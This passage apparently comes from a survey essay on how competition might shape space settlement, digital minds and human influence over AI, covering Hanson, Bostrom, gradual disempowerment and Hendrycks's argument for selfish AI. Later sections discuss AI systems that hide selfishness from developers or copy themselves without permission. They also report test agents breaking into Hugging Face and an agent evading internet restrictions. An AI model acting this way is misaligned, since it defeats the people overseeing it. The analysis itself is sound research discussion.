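The same commenter gave reasons why attackers might have the advantage. A small craft can dodge a distant weapon by repeatedly changing course, but the most efficient structures in space may be too large to do this. Defenders might have to build smaller, less efficient ones. He also worried about destructive chain reactions, such as making a star explode or collapsing large bodies into black holes. An attacker who could trigger one with few resources might destroy a system it couldn't capture.

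The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if something pushed a small region into a more stable state, the change could spread outward at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Based on what the best-informed people he knew had told him, the commenter thought there was maybe a 40 per cent chance that someone in our universe could cause this. Nobody gains resources from it, so he treated it separately from defence dominance. Another reader found it contradictory to call space defence-dominant if one attacker could destroy everything.

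Defending a star against vacuum decay would require preventing anyone within reach from starting it, because fortifying the star wouldn't stop it. A single power would find this easier than a group of rivals would, but it would have to police its most distant settlements as closely as its own capital. Hanson's account of the frontier suggests that it might lose control of those settlements.

The power to destroy everything can also help someone who never uses it. Dai argues that the more altruistic side can't copy a threat of mutual destruction, and illustrates this with a game between two players, A and B. A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2, and shared ruin at 0. B values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first, then B. Each can surrender, pass or press a button that gives whoever presses it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both. If both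 pass, each has an even chance of winning.

If B gets a turn, B will press, because pressing is worth 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5. A can predict this, so passing is worth only 1.2 to A, compared with 1.8 for pressing and 2 for surrendering. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button. This happens because A would rather see B win than run a 40 per cent risk of ruin, while B considers ruin no worse than defeat. A more reliable button would change A's choice only if it raised A's chance of winning above two thirds.

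Dai mentions another way that sharing space could differ from dividing a fixed total. Black holes can absorb waste entropy, and their capacity to do so grows with the square of their mass. If this were the best use of matter, an owner with twice as much matter could get four times as much value from it. Two rivals who divided the universe equally would then each get only a quarter of the value available to a single owner, unless they agreed to pool their matter.

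### Meeting other civilisations

A power that ruled alone on Earth might still have rivals elsewhere. Hanson wrote his 1998 paper partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of them. He cites a survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun, which found that the matter around each star intercepted less than 1 per cent of its light. If his model is right, a wave of settlers could have passed through long ago, taken the resources that allow rapid growth and left the rest. The wave would also have left debris, and its front should be visible somewhere as a wall of activity.

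The other explanation is that hardly any civilisations exist. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if travel between galaxies is fairly easy, civilisations could have reached us from many other galaxies as well as from our own, which makes the silence harder to explain in any other way.

A questioner at Carlsmith's talk worried that a civilisation which limited competition to protect good values would be helpless if it met aliens who hadn't. Carlsmith agreed that it would probably lose to a fully grown power-maximising civilisation or end up in a wasteful arms race with it. But he guessed life is so rare that nobody else is within reach. Sandberg notes that if civilisations start far enough apart, the expansion of the universe will keep them from ever competing for the same galaxies.

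If civilisations are closer together, Sandberg advises aiming for galaxies at about the typical distance between them. Most of the resources worth claiming early lie there, since nearer regions are small and others will probably have taken the more distant ones. A civilisation could follow this advice without letting its own members race one another. It could forbid locust-like values at home and still send out probes at full speed, as the Eudaimonians do, provided it began before its neighbours had taken too much.

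## What competition could do to digital minds

Settling galaxies takes millions of years, but selection could take only a few years to change a population of minds that run as software. A digital mind might be an AI system that engineers design from scratch, or an upload, which is a computer model of one person's brain precise enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody can make an upload yet. In a 2004 paper, Bostrom supposes that someone learns to freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices and run the resulting map of neurons on a powerful computer.

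### Why software would evolve faster than people

People evolve slowly because they take a long time to reproduce. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children each on average according to a 1953 study. Even those children needed about fifteen years to mature. A copy of an upload is an adult immediately, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less.

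Suppose one individual in a thousand has a trait that leads to 1 per cent more descendants in each generation. The trait would take about 700 generations to spread to half the population. That is over 17,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, but about 13 years if it lasts a week.

Copies also inherit more than children do, because a copy starts out knowing everything its original had learned. And engineers could edit a mind and test the change on thousands of copies instead of waiting for a chance mutation. Assadi suggests that under uncontrolled competition digital minds might come to focus better, take more joy in their work or be more afraid of doing it badly. An employer might find joy and fear equally useful, though the difference would matter a great deal to the workers.

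Exact copying could also leave selection with little variation to act on. Shulman expects this with space probes, but Bostrom doubts it would hold for uploads, because they would keep learning, adding new abilities and combining parts of different minds, with results nobody could fully predict. The first uploads would differ from one another anyway, and some would happily give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as they could.

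### From 50 dollars an hour to 1

Suppose a digital worker costs $1 an hour to run and earns $50. Copying it is profitable, so people keep making copies until competition for the same jobs pushes pay close to $1. If pay halves whenever the number of workers doubles, it reaches $1 in fewer than six doublings, or less than six weeks at one doubling a week. A human population growing at 1 per cent a year would need about 390 years to grow by the same factor.

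Now suppose one worker rests a tenth of the time. At $50 an hour, this worker averages $45 and has $44 left after paying its $1 running cost. Once pay falls to $1.05, it averages about 94 cents, which no longer covers that cost. A worker who never rests still has 5 cents an hour left after costs and can save up for another copy.

Most people might refuse to live like this, but the argument holds if even one capable person would accept, because that person's copies can fill all the jobs. It is also much the same whether an employer owns the copies or they own themselves. Hanson told Gizmodo that supply and demand don't determine whether digital workers would be slaves or citizens, and that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence.

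Rest could survive if it made the remaining hours at least 11 per cent more productive. Copying also makes rest cheaper. One worker could rest for 2.4 hours and then make 100 copies, each of which starts refreshed and works for 21.6 hours. The break costs $2.40, or about a tenth of a cent per hour of work. Every copy remembers the break, but only about one in 900 of the hours the workers live through is spent resting.

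### Bostrom's two scenarios

Low pay doesn't by itself make minds any less human. Bostrom describes two ways in which the pressure to cut costs might do so.

In the first, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so firms begin to rent them out. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can hire an arithmetic module when the accounts are due. Later it hires a module to put its thoughts into words, and then another to examine its goals and manage its affairs. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

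Bostrom worries that the modules and the organisations they form may both be incapable of having experiences. People generally assume that a corporation has no feelings beyond those of its staff, and that a surgeon does not wrong a diseased piece of brain by removing it. The rich but unconscious world he warns of could therefore come about without any upload deciding to stop being conscious.

This depends on whether splitting minds up is efficient. Bostrom accepts that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, in which case the best worker might still be a whole mind of roughly human size. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, because the human design may be best only for brains made of neurons. Firms face a similar choice when they decide what to outsource, since contracts and supervision cost money. Minds would presumably stop outsourcing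 once managing the modules used more resources than outsourcing saved.

In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Bostrom's examples include humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting. People enjoy these things because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If the most successful workers of the future do nothing but repetitive drudgery, enjoying such things will put a worker at a disadvantage.

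Dancing produces no food, but Bostrom argues that a love of it could still evolve, because many such activities are signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow an extravagant tail, so a peahen who prefers such tails tends to get a healthy mate. Similarly, someone who dances well or makes a whole room laugh shows physical or mental fitness that others can't easily observe directly.

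These displays lose their advantage when nobody needs the signal. Uploads reproduce by copying, so they don't have to attract a mate. An employer or ally who wanted to know what an upload was like might be able to have an auditor inspect its mind. Bostrom points out that professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits. The displays that survived might also be worthless in themselves. He cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

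The signalling explanation fits dancing better than it fits friendship or parental love, because friendship also secures help and parental love also keeps children alive. Uploads that worked in teams would still need to trust one another, so friendship might remain useful even if dancing no longer was.

### *The Age of Em*

The fullest account of such an economy is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson assumes that brain emulations, which he calls ems, become cheap before other kinds of AI reach human level, and he uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out how ems would live.

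Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. In the earlier example, a worker might earn as much as $4 an hour, which leaves some room for leisure. His ems work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. In his scenario, most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. The economy doubles every few weeks. Most workers' tasks are done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and retire or end at the end of it. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because most of them never need to sleep or relax.

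Hanson still thinks ems would have lives worth living. They would be poor but wouldn't suffer hunger, pain or disease, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. They would also remain recognisably human, because brains are too complex to redesign beyond a few adjustments. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that ems would have mostly the same desires as humans, even where those desires no longer served a purpose. He thinks ems would be more likely to become less interested in art, sex or parenting than to lose a major human capacity completely. And since productive people tend to be happier, he thinks selection for productivity would favour happy minds.

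Hanson thinks ems wouldn't regard the end of a short-lived copy as a death, but as a part of their lives that they had chosen not to remember. He also says that being an em seems good to most ems. But their approval is weak evidence that their lives are good, because employers would have little reason to copy anyone who hated the life. If wellbeing consists only in how a life feels from the inside, it doesn't matter how the approval came about. Someone who thinks a good life also needs freedom or variety could reject the em world even if every em were content. Hanson asks such people to look at it from its residents' point of view first. In a passage that an online reading group reproduces in *Superintelligence 18*, he admits that he can't confidently call them wrong if they still reject it.

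The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the digital minds Hanson describes are too human. Writing on Econlib (2016), he asks why employers wouldn't mainly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson also expects workaholics, but he thinks they would tend to be married, religious and sociable. Caplan's objection seems strongest for jobs done alone, since people who are easy to work with would be valuable in a team.

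A bigger problem is that Hanson assumes other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems appear. That now looks unlikely. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, while *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes AI systems as "rapidly acquiring sophisticated cognitive abilities". If AI systems designed from scratch do most of the work instead of ems, they may not have the human desires and feelings that Hanson relies on.

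### Owners who don't have to work

The wage argument applies only to minds that live on their wages. An upload with other income can rest as much as it likes. At a 5 per cent return, savings of about $175,000 would cover its full running cost of $8,760 a year. If pay were exactly $1 an hour, an upload that wanted to rest a tenth of the time would need savings of only about $17,500.

In Hanson's economy, returns would be much higher, so smaller savings would be enough. But an owner who spent the whole return would lose influence much faster than the less frugal owner in the earlier example. If the economy doubled every four weeks, that owner's share of total wealth would fall to about one eight-thousandth of its original size within a year.

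Biological humans could also live on capital. Hanson expects their share of wealth to fall but their total wealth to rise quickly, and in another Econlib post Caplan describes the result as "immense prosperity". Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, describes a bleaker outcome in which most humans might be very poor "idle rentiers" who barely get by on their savings. Which outcome occurs may depend on how much capital people start with and how many descendants share it. In either case, people with no assets would need someone else's support.

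If owners survive, there could still be conscious minds even if no workers have feelings. Carlsmith's distinction between labour and the things people value applies here, because unconscious workers could support conscious owners just as a machine could guard the parent's children. Bostrom himself accepts that robots without feelings might leave conscious minds better off by producing more for everyone.

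However, he gives three reasons not to rely on this. Powerful competitors might rob the owners or get governments to pass laws against their interests. The owners' preferences might change. And even if a million people wanted happy, conscious minds to exist in the distant future, each might spend nothing on it because one person's contribution would make so little difference.

### Whether selection would remove consciousness

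Carlsmith compares consciousness to holidays at a demanding firm, which gives its staff only as much time off as keeps them productive. The comparison assumes that consciousness uses resources and that a worker could do the same job without it. Nobody knows whether either assumption is true. *How to Live in the Moment* (2025) reports that leading researchers disagree about what consciousness does, and *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* adopts, only as a working hypothesis, the view that it has an important function.

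The debate is mainly about phenomenal consciousness, which is what experiences feel like, such as the way pain hurts. Philosophers sometimes imagine zombies, creatures that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, point out that if zombies were possible, feelings would make no difference to behaviour, so natural selection could not have favoured them. By the same reasoning, competition could not select against feelings either, unless they required extra computing, because an employer would see no difference between a conscious worker and a zombie with the same output and running costs. Consciousness could still disappear by accident if engineers changed whatever produced it, and nobody could tell from the workers' behaviour.

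Fitch and colleagues expect consciousness to have at least one function. Some researchers think that pleasure and pain let an animal compare very different needs, such as drinking and avoiding predators. Others associate consciousness with an unusually flexible kind of learning. If digital workers needed these abilities and could get them only by being conscious, competition would preserve consciousness. But a machine may not need what helps an animal, just as helicopters fly without feathers.

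Blindsight suggests that some perception doesn't require experience. People with damage to the visual cortex may say they see nothing in part of their field of vision, yet respond correctly to objects there. Nicholas Humphrey studied a monkey, Helen, who could still guide her movements by sight after surgeons removed her visual cortex. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) argues that feelings evolved long after brains had a shared workspace that made information available to many mental processes. If so, a digital worker might have such a workspace and feel nothing. But he also thinks a conscious self gives animals crucial psychological benefits. And blindsight is a poor substitute for normal sight, since patients often need someone to prompt them to guess.

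Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that machines lack the problem that made awareness necessary for animals. When an animal plans, it imagines the future using some of the same brain circuits it uses to see and hear, and these circuits can trigger automatic reactions such as fear. If it couldn't tell the real present from an imagined future, it might run from predators that existed only in its plans. Engineers can leave out the automatic reactions, so they conclude that a machine could have any level of intelligence without this awareness.

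The argument wouldn't apply to uploads at first, because they would inherit the brain's automatic reactions. It also concerns only a narrow ability, which the paper defines as telling the present from the past and locating oneself in the present. The paper doesn't take a position on whether this ability involves feelings. Even a machine that feels no fear has to know which situation is real before it acts.

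Consciousness might also survive competition as a by-product of something useful. A worker that plans ahead probably needs a model of itself, including what it knows and can do. If such a model is enough for consciousness, competition would preserve both. Sritriratanarak and Garcia's mathematical planner includes a representation of itself in every future it evaluates, so on this view it might be conscious even without automatic reactions. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) lists self-modelling among the features that researchers should examine in AI systems, along with others such as integration and embodiment, but doesn't claim that it is sufficient for consciousness. Outsourcing could weaken this protection, because a copy that exists for an hour to check invoices may need only a minimal model of itself.

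Competition might also remove one kind of consciousness and keep another. LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, argues that different kinds may have different functions. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, compares sensory experience with the capacity to find things pleasant or unpleasant. According to Fitch and colleagues, she shows that one could be an adaptation and the other a by-product of it. If the capacity to find things pleasant or unpleasant turned out to be dispensable, future workers might see and hear without enjoying or minding anything.

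All this assumes that software can be conscious. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* describes the opposing view, biological naturalism, which holds that only the right kind of living system can be conscious and computer chips never will be. If this view is right, consciousness would be lost as soon as software replaced people, before any selection among digital minds began. Most participants in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought conscious computer systems were possible in principle, though their opinions do not test the theory.

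Some people would welcome a workforce without consciousness. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes designing AI systems so that no theory of consciousness could apply to them. It argues that such systems would be natural caretakers for humans, who alone would have "ultimate value". Bostrom would presumably still count a world with very few conscious beings as a disaster. But if competition would otherwise produce conscious workers who lived in constant fear, unconscious workers would be better.

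### Limits on copying

Pay falls to the cost of hardware only if people are free to make copies. A government could limit the number of copies or set a minimum wage, but either policy would be hard to enforce. If the minimum wage is $10 an hour and a copy costs $1 an hour to run, an employer saves $9 an hour by using a hidden copy. Hanson told Gizmodo that the further a minimum wage rose above the natural wage, the more eagerly businesses would evade it, and that stopping them might require draconian enforcement. In *The Age of Em*, he says that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but only with strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

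Bostrom warns that a welfare program guaranteeing uploads an income would quickly go bankrupt if they could copy themselves freely. If a government promised $1 an hour each to a single upload and all its copies, and their number doubled every week, the bill would exceed a trillion dollars an hour after 40 weeks. An economy that doubled every four weeks would have grown only about a thousandfold in that time.

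A government could instead require anyone who makes a copy to give it enough capital to live on. The copy could then rest, and people would have less reason to make copies just to save a few cents an hour. Hidden copies would still be a problem, but every copy needs hardware and power, and inspectors might find those easier to detect than the copies themselves.

Competition between countries makes all these limits harder to maintain, which is one reason Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control this kind of evolution. A country that kept pay at $10 an hour would have labour costs up to ten times those of a neighbour with unlimited copying. It could tax or ban the neighbour's goods, but this wouldn't stop the neighbour from using its cheap workers to build weapons.

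## How people could keep formal control of AI and still lose influence

A country whose neighbour uses cheap digital workers has a reason to use them too, and eventually to let these workers make decisions as well as carry them out. Each system could obey its owner, and each owner could keep the legal right to overrule it, but people might still lose most of their say over what happens because using that right would put them behind their rivals.

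### Why rivals delegate to obedient systems

Suppose a shipping company lets an AI system choose its routes and suppliers, and a manager checks every decision. Each check costs $10 and catches any mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs $400. If the system is wrong one time in 20, checking saves $20 per decision on average, so it is worth doing. If the system improves until it is wrong one time in 100, checking saves only $4. A company that keeps checking is then $6 worse off per decision than a rival that has stopped.

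This calculation includes only mistakes that cost the company money. If a decision harms the town next to the port but not the company, the manager has no commercial reason to change it. The calculation also leaves out what the manager learns by checking. After ten years without practice, nobody at the company may be able to tell a good decision from a bad one, so the right to overrule the system would be of little use.

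In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of where this could lead. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, and states to face the same choice in defence and economic planning. They also point out that employing people means complying with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, while using AI systems brings few equivalent costs. The shift speeds up when people expect it. If students think software will soon do a job, fewer train for it, and employers then need the software more.

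People might lose influence before AI systems can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people without AI assistants will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. These teams might win because they are faster, even if their work consistently expresses different values. Important work could then drift away from human values while people still signed it. The study raises this as a possibility and has not observed it across the economy.

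### Wages and ownership

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, though not automatically. People can influence these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to function, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. The paper argues that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds weaken. AI may also be better than people at pursuing whatever harmful results these systems already reward.

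In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of output for over a century. So the economy is mostly people making things for other people. Most of a café's customers can buy coffee because somebody pays them to work. Workers can also strike or refuse to join an industry they dislike, but neither achieves much if the employer can run the business with software.

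The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people become richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people consume 70. If output grows to 10,000 and their consumption to 700, they are ten times as rich, but 93 per cent of output now goes to something else, such as building computers for AI-run companies. In the absolute case, those companies outbid people for land and energy, so food might become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

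*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, doubts the economic part of the argument. It points out that if people own the AI systems, the income these systems produce is capital income and goes to people. Even if AI systems earned wages, copying the systems might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax any surplus at more than 50 per cent. Competition also does not obviously require AI systems to own anything, since an investor can let an AI system make as much money as possible without supervision and keep the proceeds.

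This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor, but it is less reassuring for most individuals, since even on this view only a small fraction of people would own significant capital. Taxes could spread the income more widely, but only if governments kept collecting them and paying out the money. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* says that the organiser who wrote it had heard no especially plausible path on which human interests would still be respected, and that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

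### Culture without human carriers

Ideas, customs and art have always needed people to pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited how harmful a culture could become, because a custom that ruined the people who followed it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most texts, an ideology could keep spreading after it had ruined its human believers.

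An early example of a character spreading between AI models is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily. But it did little harm, and developers now usually adjust their products to keep the character from appearing, so the example also shows people noticing and correcting a problem.

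Human culture could survive and still lose its influence. The paper compares the position human culture might end up in to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, but these cultures have little influence over the states around them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still choose what to watch and read, and that their spending would determine what sells. Anyone who became addicted to machine-made content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were doing well. Such copying might protect people from addiction, which shows within a few years. It seems less likely to correct a comfortable belief whose harm falls on someone else or arrives much later.

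The reply also gives a more convincing version of the scenario. Suppose about 20 companies develop advanced AI, hundreds more adapt it for customers, and slightly misaligned systems bring a big competitive advantage. People who use these systems adopt beliefs that justify using them: they stop worrying about what happens in 20 years, and come to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue worthless projects of their own. Most people then prefer assistants that play down the danger. Those who want the truth can still buy truthful assistants, but they start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of resources. Competition then selects among people's beliefs about AI as well as among AI systems.

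*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of influence would start in culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics, shifted elections and damaged trust in institutions. It cites only a work from 2014 for this, which is very little support for such a strong claim. The argument that voters with distorted values would regulate badly is plausible without that claim.

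### States that no longer need their citizens

Dafoe and Duvenaud both think that governments came to treat citizens better partly because they needed them. Kulveit and colleagues look at what governments need people for, starting with taxes. They compare a future government funded by the profits of AI companies to today's rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. Rentier states depend less on their citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

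Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Automated forces might do neither, and governments could use better surveillance to stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens might need their own AI systems just to understand them.

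The comparison with oil suggests a risk but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before the money arrived. If that explanation is right, a lot depends on how strong a country's institutions are when its government stops needing its citizens' work.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most citizens could lose power, but questions whether anyone would take it from the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies. If alignment is solved, these leaders can have truthful advisers who warn them that they are about to lose control. There are only dozens of them, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, as in the arms treaty. The reply guesses that a future in which every human loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely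 as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

A defender of the paper could answer that these leaders keep their positions only under certain conditions. A chief executive who gives up market share to keep humans in charge may be replaced by someone who won't. Most AI systems will probably belong to companies and ministries, and a system that faithfully serves a ministry doesn't necessarily serve the minister, let alone the public. The objection is still strong where a few people can't be removed, such as dictators or founders with controlling shares. They could keep their influence while everyone else lost it, and the future would then depend heavily on what they valued.

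The reply also challenges the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned system that makes better decisions could give them more control over what happens to them. The parent who hires a security guard hands over the work without giving up the aim. A commenter in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* compares an AI system that accepts correction to prosthetic legs, which extend what a person can do, and an independent agent to a chair in which others carry the person. Another participant agreed, but noted that Kulveit and colleagues don't. Part of the disagreement may be about whether ordinary people would get AI that represents them, or only AI that represents the companies selling it.

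### Whether people would notice and resist

Governments could try to repair the damage, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the burden onto the state. People who had lost their wages would depend on the government for food just as it came to need them less. Laws to protect culture from AI would also give officials more power over what citizens read and hear. Giving voters more power would help to control the officials, but it would make the state more vulnerable to any influence AI had on voters' beliefs.

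Companies can also use economic power to gain political and cultural power. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing both laws and public attitudes, and AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation. According to the paper, people and institutions bring about the loss of human influence by doing what benefits them at the time. This loss doesn't require AI systems to plan a takeover together.

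Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this show people hardly fighting back. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the change. In real societies, he argues, people organise, form coalitions and become more stubborn when they feel pushed. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

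This is a fair criticism of the paper as a forecast, and it makes a smooth slide into powerlessness seem less likely. But resistance also has to overcome competition. A country that restricts AI while its rivals don't faces the choice Japan faced when Perry's steamships arrived. Jedlička himself thinks the most serious disruption may come from conflict over what people expect AI to do, possibly before AI can do it.

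*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow change gives people time to understand it, and that they could use powerful AI to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people would lose power permanently only if they lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence alone isn't enough. Most people depend completely on electricity companies, but governments can still regulate those companies or replace their managers. So the outcome depends on whether people become alarmed while they can still strike, vote out a government or switch systems off, or only after none of these works any more.

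### When replacing the people changes nothing

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar danger in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue no matter which people or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave.

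Critch illustrates this with several versions of a story about what he calls the production web. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In both, companies that automate less fall behind, and the rest increasingly trade with one another until they no longer need people. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. In a third version, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones have to follow or become less important. Every version ends with the companies using up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

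Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept and comments as tkgilbert, argues that the roles in such a process matter more than which companies fill them. To predict what will happen, he would look at monopolies, unions and regulators before any one company's intentions. So replacing a reckless chief executive may achieve little. Critch recommends making individual AI systems care about human survival, reducing competitive pressure, and getting companies to deal with one another more cooperatively. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and supports one in which private regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI risks.

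The AI in the production web may not be obedient. Critch says that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training that only roughly amount to maximising production. If their systems did what shareholders wanted, the companies could automate just as fully and still stop before the oxygen ran out, because shareholders need it to survive. They might fail to stop if each company did only a tiny part of the damage, but then they would have the same problem as the fish farmers, which common rules could solve.

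His story about war depends less on misaligned objectives. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to destroy the other if its system detects one. In one version the response is automatic, while in the other human officers have orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. Keeping a person in the loop adds little safety if that person has to rely on the system's report and has no time to check it. The story assumes that the officers follow their orders, though real officers might hesitate.

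### Natural selection and domestication

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition would also change the AI systems themselves. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, because developers build different systems for different customers, base new ones on the designs and data of old ones, and make more copies of those that sell.

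Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, by which he means systems that spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and a rival tells its system not to get caught. If breaking a rule earns $150,000 and carries a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine, the rival gains $50,000 on average each time. Other companies may then copy its system. A system deeply involved in a company's daily work also has an advantage, because it is inconvenient to switch off.

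Humans evolved to cooperate partly because the people they helped could return the favour or were relatives. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from far more capable machines, which would have little to gain from people's favours and wouldn't be related to them.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dogs meet those conditions, but breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Selection produces selfishness in the wild because nobody chooses which animals reproduce. AI systems are closer to domesticated animals, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and withdraw. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow a feature from a competitor, whereas evolution in the wild mostly happens through small changes within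 a family line.

They also argue that competition doesn't always make products more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

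The rule-breaking example works the same way. If inspectors raise the chance of a fine from 10 to 20 per cent, the rival loses $50,000 on average each time it breaks the rule, and selection favours the law-abiding system. But regulators would have to anticipate far more kinds of failure than they do with aircraft or reactors, and engineers understand much less about how AI systems work inside. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge both problems but don't think either would make selection blind, since breeders improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

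A clever system might pretend to be gentle so that developers kept copying it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so deception can't explain how selfishness first evolved. But selfishness could arise another way, such as a side effect of training, and selection could then favour the systems that hid it best. Boudry and Friederich agree that a deceptive system could still cause a catastrophe, but say natural selection would be the explanation only if the trait had built up over many generations and developers had failed to select against it.

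They also agree with Hendrycks that selection could produce the selfishness he fears among systems that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human permission and compete for money and computing power. Domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe either, because an army might deliberately select the most lethal ones. But they think intelligent machines would probably plan their own development and leave little to blind selection.

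Their reply persuasively answers the claim that selfish machines are the default outcome. It answers Kulveit and colleagues less well, because the breeders are themselves competing. A company will select systems that obey it and help it win. Passengers could reward safer airlines because the danger was obvious and they were the ones at risk. A customer who buys a cheap, reliable product from a company with no human managers has no comparable reason to complain, even if everyone slowly loses influence as more companies do the same.

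### The race among AI developers in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is clear evidence of competitive pressure, since the company made its restraint depend on how far ahead it was.

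OpenAI did stop some of its work. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, says the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, when an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause. Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered all other training, evaluation and use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

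So competition didn't prevent a leading developer from stopping work that it presumably wanted to finish. But the August pause was short, and both pauses followed failures that OpenAI could hardly ignore. They don't show how long OpenAI would hold back if a rival were about to overtake it.

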